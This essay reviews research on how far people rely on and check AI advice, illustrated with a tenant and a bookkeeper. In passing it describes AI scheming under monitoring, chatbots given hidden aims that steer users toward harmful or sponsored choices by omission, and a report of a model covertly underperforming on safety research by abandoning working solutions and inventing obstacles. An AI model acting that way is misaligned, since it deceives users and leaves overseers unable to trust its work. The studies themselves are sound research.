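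Perret and colleagues compare the patient deceiver to what AI safety researchers call scheming, in which an AI system behaves well while its developers monitor it closely and pursues other goals when they stop. They suggest that models like theirs could help developers decide how often to audit such systems. Their model is limited for this purpose because it fixes the rate of checking in advance, never allows lost trust to return, and gives both players the same abilities, although an AI might be better than a person at predicting when the other side will check.

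### Whether a check for mistakes also catches manipulation

The tenant has to guard against both honest errors and manipulation, much as a sparrow does against both cats and hawks. In *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?*, Brilot, Bateson and colleagues (2012) use signal detection theory to ask whether a bird should flee more readily from cats when hawks become more common.

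Brilot and colleagues find that if flying into a tall tree also gives a bird some protection from hawks, then more hawks are a reason to do it at fainter signs of a cat. If it is no better than doing nothing when a hawk attacks, the bird should ignore the number of hawks when deciding how to respond to cats. They expected that a bird that couldn't easily tell the two predators apart should be warier of both, but in their model this confusion makes no difference by itself.

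The volunteer at the tenants' charity can use the same reasoning. Her ten-minute check was worth making when the chance of a 210-minute mistake was above 4.8%. Suppose a draft has a 3% chance of an honest error and a separate 2% chance of manipulation that would do the same harm. If her check catches both, the total is 5% and the check is worthwhile. If it catches only honest errors, she shouldn't make it, because 3% is below the threshold and the check does nothing about the manipulation.

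Checking that a quoted clause exists catches invented quotations but not selective ones. Asking the same chatbot to double-check its answer may catch a slip, but if the agency has told it not to mention early exits, it will probably leave them out again. Someone worried about manipulation should therefore consult a source that doesn't share the chatbot's incentives, which will also catch many honest errors.

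Brilot and colleagues also find that a harmless animal that resembles a predator can make prey slower to respond to the real one. Honest errors could have a similar effect on people. If a chatbot often leaves things out by accident, a tenant who notices a missing clause may assume that was an accident too.

### Experiments with hidden aims

Three experiments published in 2025 and 2026 gave a chatbot a hidden aim and measured how far people followed it. In one, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options for dealing with a hypothetical problem, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The problem was either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a friend. One option was good for the user and three were harmful. Some participants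 talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one that earned points for steering them to a particular harmful option.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of them chose a sponsored book, about the share expected by chance. Others used a chatbot built on one of five leading AI models. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions, tried to persuade people to choose them, or tried to persuade people without their noticing.

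| | With a manipulative chatbot | With the comparison chatbot | Share who noticed the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful purchase (Sabour and colleagues) | 61% | 28% | 13% |
| Moved to a harmful way of coping (Sabour and colleagues) | 42% | 13% | 8% |
| Chose a sponsored book (Salvi and colleagues) | 61% | 27% | 22% |
| Chose a sponsored book when the chatbot hid its intent (Salvi and colleagues) | 41% | 27% | 15% |

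The shares of participants who noticed are not fully comparable. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had perceived any bias, while Sabour and colleagues counted those who mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted, which probably misses some. Sabour and colleagues also gave a chatbot with a hidden aim a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. It was no more effective at moving people to harmful options than a chatbot with only the hidden aim, but 29% of participants in the purchase scenarios mentioned an ulterior motive, so the techniques mainly made the aim easier to notice. Their abstract gives a figure of 36% for harmful purchases with the neutral chatbot, but their results give 28%.

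The book chatbots could usually promote sponsored books without lying, so a fact-checker looking for false statements would have missed most of what they did. They made false claims about sponsored books only slightly more often than about the others. They more often attached warnings to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were most strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book.

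It is less clear that the readers were worse off. When offered a dollar in place of the book, those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. Under the definition used here, advice is manipulation only if the user would object to how it was shaped, and most of these readers didn't object strongly enough to change their decision. The harmful purchases in the other experiment are a clearer case, but they were hypothetical.

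### Telling people about the motive

In the credit card experiments, people who learned about an incentive trusted the advice less. Disclosure had much less effect in the bookshop. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled these "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't use it to judge what the chatbot told them. Participants in the credit card experiments had little to think about except the incentive, while the readers also had a chatbot giving them reasons that fitted their tastes.

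More detailed warnings may work better. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. For about half of them, a display named the chatbot's tactics, highlighted the words it used and explained what aim they might serve. Participants without the display moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point belief scale, and those with it moved 3.3 points. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the 15.3 points could come from discussing the topic at all.

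Even with the display, people showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They disputed the chatbot's claims or reasoning in 28.4% and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Disputing what a chatbot says is a reasonable way to catch honest errors, but it gives little protection against a chatbot that misleads by leaving things out.

The display also drew on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which nobody would have in ordinary use. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had somewhat more success with a different task. They collected 1,035 conversations in which people sought everyday advice, measured how far each person's beliefs moved, and had AI models predict the changes.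 The predictions correlated with the measured changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them.

### How often AI manipulates people

People deciding how much to trust an AI system need to know how likely it is to manipulate them, but nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiments measured how far people follow a manipulative chatbot. They can't show how often people meet one, because the researchers decided which chatbots would manipulate. Surveys of users would miss most cases if people notice manipulation as rarely as they did in these experiments. Researchers who read real transcripts would often have to guess what the system, or whoever configured it, was trying to achieve.

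A good average record doesn't settle the question either, because an AI can do worse work on one kind of task without telling anyone. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as AI capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

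OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. The company's monitors mostly missed the problem. Someone who had measured the model's error rate on capabilities research and applied it to safety research would have trusted the model too much.

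This was research work rather than advice to the public, and it doesn't show that chatbots mislead tenants. In the inspection game, the tenant should check whenever the agency manipulates more than 2% of its answers, but she can't find out whether it does.

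## Do people accept AI advice too often or too seldom?

A tenant who can't find out how often a chatbot misleads her has to rely on her general habits with advice. Psychologists have measured these habits in experiments, mostly using wrong answers that served nobody's interests. In some experiments, people accept so many wrong answers that they would do better without the AI, while in others they overrule it so often that they would do better accepting all of its answers.

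### How to tell whether reliance is too high

Many researchers use the simpler definition mentioned earlier, which counts every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, uses it, for example. In *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that this definition can lead to contradictions.

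In the earlier example, the tenant and the chatbot disagreed on 34 questions about leases, and the chatbot was right on 27 of them. Suppose she goes with the chatbot on 29 of the 34 but can't tell which of its answers are wrong. She will accept about six wrong answers and reject about four right ones. She is relying on the chatbot too little, even though most of her mistakes look like over-reliance, because she would get three more answers right if she followed it every time.

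Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational person who has the same information, and they call the rate at which that person relies on the AI appropriate. They also measure how much people lose by relying on the AI too often or too seldom, and how much they lose by relying on it on the wrong occasions.

Suppose a bookkeeper and a chatbot each judge whether expenses are tax-deductible, and they disagree on 200 of them. The chatbot is right about 80 of the 100 expenses with typed receipts and 20 of the 100 with handwritten ones. The bookkeeper accepts the chatbot's answer for 70 of the expenses with typed receipts and 50 of those with handwritten ones.

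| | How to choose | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the chatbot, or never | 100 |
| Benchmark | Follow it on every typed receipt and no handwritten one | 160 |
| Best score at his reliance level | Follow it on every typed receipt and 20 handwritten ones | 148 |
| His actual score | Follow it on 70 typed receipts and 50 handwritten ones | 112 |

The appropriate level of reliance is 50% and his is 60%, so he over-relies on the chatbot. Over-reliance accounts for only 12 (160 − 148) of the 48 right answers he misses. He loses the other 36 (148 − 112) by following the chatbot on the wrong receipts. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. They express each as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark. Here, the shares are 20% and 60%.

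They measure losses in results because relying on AI advice too much or too little is sometimes harmless. If the bookkeeper and the chatbot were both guessing, he would score the same whichever he followed.

### Three experiments measured again

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was much better at the task. In every version of the experiment, always following the AI would have been more accurate than the participants were. It would even have been more accurate than accepting the AI's verdicts as often as the participants did but choosing perfectly when to accept them, so the participants must have relied on the AI too little.

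Gagan Bansal and his colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. With the AI's help, participants did better than either they or the AI would have done alone. Bansal's team suspected that participants relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on it too much, with or without explanations, but found that this did very little harm. Participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, and nearly all of the shortfall came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

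In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues, people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the case, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Those who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have made them follow the AI closer to the right number of times, without helping them tell when it was right.

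The benchmark in this method may be too demanding. Every hotel review is different, so a calculation fitted to the results can treat accidental features of a review as clues that a rational person would have used. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together, which makes the benchmark easier to reach, and came to the same conclusions. The method also requires data on what people would have answered without the AI, which many experiments with chatbots don't record.

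### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, with predictions registered in advance. Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

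Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first study, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

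The table shows how often participants answered correctly in this study and in the third, which tested the effect of pay and feedback. The figures for participants who had the chatbot include questions they answered without consulting it.

| | Without the chatbot | With it, when it was right | With it, when it was wrong | With it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 46% | 71% | 32% | 51% |
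| Third study, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Third study, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% |

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every wrong answer that a participant followed as a case of surrender. But some participants may have checked an answer and missed the mistake, and others would have made the same mistake alone. People without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people are most tempted to give even without it.

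The fall in accuracy therefore measures the harm better than the 80% follow rate does. In the first study, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when people worked alone. If the chatbot made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did.

On average, though, participants with the chatbot did slightly better than those without it. The chatbot was right about as often as they were, so someone who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones had no reason to overrule it. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. Still, participants could easily have done better by checking the chatbot's answers, since adding up the prices of a bat and a ball takes only a moment.

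In the third study, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%). Pay and feedback together made them more selective about which answers to follow. Since the same people received both, we can't tell how much each contributed.

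The evidence of over-reliance is nevertheless clearest in this group. They were right 64% of the time on their own, well above the chatbot's 50%, but only 63% of the time with its help. When the chatbot was wrong, they did 19 points worse than alone. The 64% is based on one question per person, so it could be off by six or seven points.

In the second study, Shaw and Nave tested a time limit of 30 seconds per question. The limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but it hardly changed how often participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without). Differences between people mattered more. Participants who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test tended to follow fewer.

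### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online and an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always answered incorrectly.

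In the first experiment, participants left 36% of questions unanswered without AI, but 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the shares were 44% and 3%. Three larger experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants asked for it.

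| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, for money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, repeated | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, for money and with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, for money and with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

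Participants who had the AI gave fewer right answers in total than those without it, so some must have dropped a right answer they remembered, or could have worked out, in favour of the AI's wrong one. In the repeated experiment with money, a participant with average results would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI, and about 3 cents without it.

Money made people ask the AI less often and overrule it more, but even then few of them declined to answer. Money had a similar, fairly small effect on saying "I don't know" with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having the AI would weaken that effect.

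Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had little reason to expect that. They didn't know which model they were using, and better-known models got most of these questions right fairly often when the researchers tried them. In the first experiment with money, people without the AI rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 when they weren't paid, and were right 28% of the time. If they have to answer, someone that unsure of their memory should accept advice from any source they think is right more than 30% of the time. With 10 cents to gain or lose, they should answer whenever they think the advice is more than 50% likely to be right.

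The participants' real mistake may therefore have been to assume that a chatbot knows such details. Their average confidence rose to 76 with the AI, but only 10% of their answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. In that case, using the AI's answer would often be better than saying "I don't know".

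### An aid that people should have obeyed

Engineers and psychologists who study automation have long worried both about people ignoring machines, which they call "disuse", and about people obeying them, which they call "misuse". Research on human advice suggests that people rely too little on advice from others. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, although meeting in the middle would be more accurate.

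Work on algorithms then produced two well-known results that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Shaw and Nave suggest that appreciation is common in structured tasks.

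Experiments on simple visual tasks give clearer evidence of under-reliance, because researchers can calculate the best possible score. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people pictures made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was 52 to 48. Before each picture, a computer aid gave its answer, such as "Orange". Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after each picture they learned whether their own answer was right.

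Participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% of the time with it. They would have done better by copying its verdict every time. Combining its evidence optimally with their own would have made them right about 96% of the time. In a third version of the experiment, which added points for right answers, participants again scored below the aid, although the gap was just small enough that chance could explain it.

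Participants did use the aid. If they chose at random when to follow it, a score of 90% implies that they followed it in about two-thirds of disagreements. In two of the three versions, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, but participants seem to have made little or no use of that number. By contrast, participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to use an AI's confidence scores, perhaps because those were easier to interpret than a label such as "Orange 2.14".

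Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, used a similar task to test when people use an aid worst. They gave 127 participants aids of different reliability and tasks of different difficulty. Participants with an aid always fell short of the best possible score, but they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid is most useful.

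Signal detection theory shows why people should defer so much to a good aid. Suppose both colours are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the aid is right 93% of the time, a person should overrule it only when their own impression favours the other colour by more than 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. The next table shows how many of the aid's mistakes someone would correct by following this rule exactly. In the table, d′ measures how well the person can tell the two colours apart without help.

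| Aid's accuracy | Odds needed to overrule it | Mistakes corrected if d′ is 1 | Mistakes corrected if d′ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 54% | 79% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 19% | 62% |
| 93% | 13 to 1 | 2% | 38% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | less than 0.1% | 10% |

A person with a d′ of 1 and a 93% accurate aid should therefore accept 98% of its mistakes. If they tried to catch more, they would overrule too many of its correct verdicts. Earlier research had found that people become more willing to answer "orange" when an aid gives that answer, but by less than they should. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this strategy "sluggish". The table suggests why it would do the most harm with the most accurate aids, since the required odds rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%.

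### Why the experiments disagree

The experimenters chose how accurate the AI would be, which largely determined whether participants could rely on it too much or too little. For example, nobody can rely too little on an AI that is always wrong.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI | Better simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and McCarley, first version | 84% | 93% | 90% | Always follow the AI |
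| Shaw and Nave, first study | 46% | 50% | 51% | Either, with little difference |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | 64% | 50% | 63% | Ignore the AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, without pay | 28% | Close to 0% | 9% | Ignore the AI |

People did not do much better in any of these cases than the more accurate of the two would have done alone. The same habit could produce all four results. Suppose the tenant sides with a chatbot in three-quarters of their disagreements, regardless of its accuracy. If the chatbot is right 90 times in 100, she will get about 85 questions right, compared with 90 if she always followed it. If it is right 50 times in 100, she will get about 55 right, compared with 70 if she ignored it. An experimenter would report under-reliance if the tenant used the better chatbot and over-reliance if she used the worse one.

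People adjust their reliance on an AI to its quality, but perhaps not enough. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that their participants did not increase their reliance enough as the aid got better. In the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, people relied less on the worst adviser once they knew its accuracy.

What people know about the AI could explain part of the difference. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants may have overestimated a model they knew nothing about. Lack of knowledge can't explain why Bartlett and McCarley's participants overruled an aid they knew was 93% accurate. They may have trusted their own eyes too much, or tried to catch the 7% of verdicts that were wrong.

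The style of the advice may also matter. A chatbot answers in fluent sentences, often with reasons, while the aid in the dot experiments gave a single word and sometimes a number. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, and Shaw and Nave give a similar explanation. Neither team compared fluent answers with one-word answers, so this is a guess. In Bansal's experiment, adding explanations to the AI's answers did not significantly change participants' scores or either kind of loss.

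The tasks also differed in whether people had an impression of their own to compare with the aid's answer. People looking at a picture of dots always have one, but someone trying to remember a turtle's colour in an animated film may not.

The effect of having people answer alone first is less clear. Fogliato's participants came closer to the appropriate level of reliance when they answered first. But in Bartlett and McCarley's study, people saw the aid's verdict before the picture, which should have made it easy to defer, and they still relied on it too little. Bartlett and McCarley also cite earlier research in which the order made little difference. Choosing to ask for advice doesn't seem essential either, since Marcoccia and colleagues found much the same effect when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

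### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary them within one experiment. They could first measure how often each participant is right alone, and then assign participants AIs that are right 50%, 70%, 90% or 97% of the time on the same kind of question. The AIs' mistakes should be ones that real models make, because mistakes planted by a researcher may be easier or harder to notice.

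Half of the participants could see the AI's answer as a bare label and half as a chatbot's usual paragraph. Within each half, the researchers could tell only some people how accurate the AI was. Some participants should answer alone before they see the advice, so that the researchers can calculate their reliance level and both kinds of loss. Others should see the advice immediately, as most chatbot users do, to test whether answering first changes the result.

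If people knew only the AI's general accuracy, the appropriate level of reliance would jump from 0% to 100% once the AI became more accurate than they were. With useful clues in each case, it would rise more gradually as the AI's accuracy increased. If people adjust too little to accuracy, their actual reliance will rise even more slowly, so they will rely on the AI too much when its accuracy is low and too little when it is high. If fluency matters, people who see full paragraphs will rely on the AI more at every level of accuracy, and the AI will have to be more accurate before they stop relying on it too much.

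Knowing the crossing point would also help us predict what will happen as chatbots improve. If it is at 80%, people would accept too much advice from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. If the chatbot improved to 90% and their habits stayed the same, they would accept too little.

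## Does checking change with error rates, costs and stakes as the models predict?

According to the models, people should check a chatbot less as its mistakes become rarer, and more again if it gets worse. They should also check more when a mistake would do more harm, and usually less when checking takes more effort. Experiments offer evidence on all of these predictions, but few measured how long people spent checking. Most measured how many of a machine's mistakes people caught, which depends on skill as well as effort.

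### Machines that rarely fail

Pilots and plant operators faced this problem long before chatbots existed. An autopilot works almost all the time, and the pilot has to notice the rare failure while doing other jobs. Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor a reliable machine too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence and found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and they can't overcome it with simple practice.

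Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that we can't say someone monitors "too little" without knowing how much monitoring would be right. An operator who glances at a reliable gauge once a minute may miss a ten-second fault and still be making the best use of her time, because every extra glance would take time from her other tasks. They also thought that calling operators complacent blamed the wrong people. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes them as writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

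Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the missing standard for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks and a computer handled one of them. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and found the one with the lowest penalty. They then applied this model to results from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation was always highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient, since they had more and more reason to trust the machine. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the poor monitoring was not consistent with complacency.

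Their model also had the less expected result that the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. The bookkeeper, by contrast, should check less when his chatbot makes fewer mistakes. A model can produce this result by requiring the operator to catch every fault before a deadline. If a fault becomes dangerous after ten seconds, she has to look at least every ten seconds, whether faults come once an hour or once a year. The bookkeeper can let some mistakes through, so how much he should check depends on how common they are.

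### Why people miss rare things

People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. In later research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

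A rational person would show some of this pattern too, even though it looks like carelessness. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that people searching for rare targets usually make fewer false alarms as well as more misses. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, and they also seem to give up searching sooner. The volunteer at the tenants' charity should likewise demand stronger evidence before calling a draft wrong when wrong drafts become rarer.

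We can calculate that someone with a d′ of 2 who only wants to be right as often as possible will miss 16% of the targets if half of the pictures contain one, and 54% if one picture in ten does. The second figure is close to what *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found among people who label examples for AI systems. When targets made up 10% of the examples, the average person missed 51.1% of the targets.

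That threshold would be bad for airport security, where missing a gun does far more harm than searching a bag unnecessarily. Some misses are also slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people looking for rare targets get into the habit of responding too quickly. When people could correct their last response, they caught many of their own mistakes.

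Adding more checkers and going with the majority can increase misses when most people miss the target. If nine people check independently, the majority misses a target 27% of the time when each person has a 40% chance of missing it, but 73% of the time when that chance is 60%. This happened in one of the labelling study's experiments, where the miss rate for rare targets rose as the researchers combined more judgements.

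*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also overlook an AI's mistakes when the mistakes are rare. Participants saw 120 cloudy images, each with ten letter-like shapes, and had to say whether any shape was a perfect T. A simulated AI put a blue box around anything it classified as a T. The researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%, told participants only that it might not always be right, and gave them no feedback.

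Even a poor AI made the task easier on the images it got right. But when the AI was very accurate, participants became less likely to notice its mistakes. They also did much worse when it missed a T than when it boxed the wrong shape. People can check a box by looking at the shape inside it, but they have to search the whole image to find a missed T. The tenant has the same difficulty when a chatbot leaves out a clause.

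Participants could catch a smaller share of the more accurate AI's mistakes without letting more through. The AI made 60 mistakes in 120 images at 50% accuracy and six at 95%. A participant who missed all six would have let through as many mistakes as one who caught 54 of the 60.

### Higher stakes and easier checks

The best-known test of how effort and stakes affect reliance on AI is a set of five experiments from 2023 by Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Seeing an explanation along with the AI's answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the mazes were hard, but made little difference when they were easy. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance further, and so did larger rewards.

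These results fit the models well. An explanation saves effort only if checking it is easier than doing the task. People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can read an explanation of it, but an explanation of a large maze may spare them a long search. Vasconcelos's team argued that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations hadn't made checking much easier.

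Newer experiments with chatbots give similar but weaker evidence about stakes. Money led participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study to overrule the AI more often, and pay combined with feedback led those in Shaw and Nave's study to reject more of the AI's wrong answers. But the amounts were tiny compared with the £4,000 the tenant could lose by leaving her flat too early.

Shaw and Nave's time limit partly tests what happens when checking becomes harder. It should have led participants to check less and follow more wrong answers, but it made little difference. Participants may already have been checking so little that they could hardly check less.

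Matzen and colleagues varied the stakes by telling some participants that images with a T mattered most and others that images without one did. This had little effect on how well people spotted wrong boxes, but participants told to take special care with images without a T became better at finding Ts that the AI had missed. The AI had left those images unmarked, so the instruction probably led people to search where they would otherwise have relied on the AI. If the same holds for chatbots, telling users to "look for clauses the answer leaves out" may work better than telling them "this is important".

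### Noticing that an AI has got worse

A person can respond to a fall in reliability only if they notice it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 rounds, participants first learned how reliable the aid was, usually from 60 outputs. They then checked 100 more outputs and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. Its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning.

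The table shows the probability that a typical participant had reported a failure by the end of the round, calculated from the curves Tan and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Fall in reliability | Aid was 75% reliable at first | Aid was 90% reliable at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Detection took time. After only 20 outputs, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of having reported even a 10-point fall.

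Tan and colleagues emphasise the size of the fall in accuracy that people had an even chance of reporting. After 100 outputs, this was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They suggest that people with the better aid dismissed its early mistakes as bad luck. But people with the worse aid also reported a failure 31% of the time when nothing had changed, so part of the difference is that they were more willing to report one.

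Participants were better at telling a 5-point fall in accuracy from no fall when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%. They reported a fall more often when there had been one, by 46 percentage points for the 90% aid and 37 for the 75% aid. This makes sense because a fall from 90% to 85% increases the number of mistakes by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth.

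People probably could not have done much better. Suppose someone counts every mistake the 90% aid makes and reports a failure if there are 15 or more in 100 outputs. If mistakes occur at random, she will detect a 5-point fall in accuracy 54% of the time and raise a false alarm 7% of the time, which is about what the typical participant achieved. The comparison is rough, since the experiment may have spread the mistakes more evenly than chance would. But it suggests that even someone who pays full attention will often miss a small change in accuracy over 100 outputs.

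Chatbot users have less information than the participants in this experiment, who checked every output and knew to watch for a decline. If the bookkeeper checks one summary in ten, he will need 1,000 summaries to collect as much evidence. Under the models, he has good reason to check few summaries while his chatbot is reliable, but checking so few will make him slow to notice when it stops being reliable.

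### Telling people to be sceptical

One possible remedy is to tell people to stay on their guard. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people. Participants first classified images on their own. Some separated real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. In a second session, they classified images with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first third. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90% for the last third.

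The researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. This made almost no difference to how often people took the advice. The cautioned group accepted 44% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 46% in the other group. The caution slightly reduced how much people gained from right answers, so the cautioned group did no better overall and perhaps a little worse.

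The participants' scores may explain this. On their own, they had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to being right about 68% of the time for someone who doesn't lean towards either category. With the 90% accurate AI, their d′ was about 2.0, or 84% right. They would have done better by copying the AI, so they were already relying on it too little, and more scepticism was the wrong advice. Scepticism could have helped in the middle of the session, when the AI was right only 60% of the time on average. The cautioned group's d′ was then 1.4 and the other group's was 1.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

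Participants' ratings of their own trust changed noticeably only after the AI's accuracy dropped below 75%. Peters and Scharlau write in their discussion that trust fell, but in their abstract that it rose. Participants' performance returned to its earlier level once the AI's accuracy recovered.

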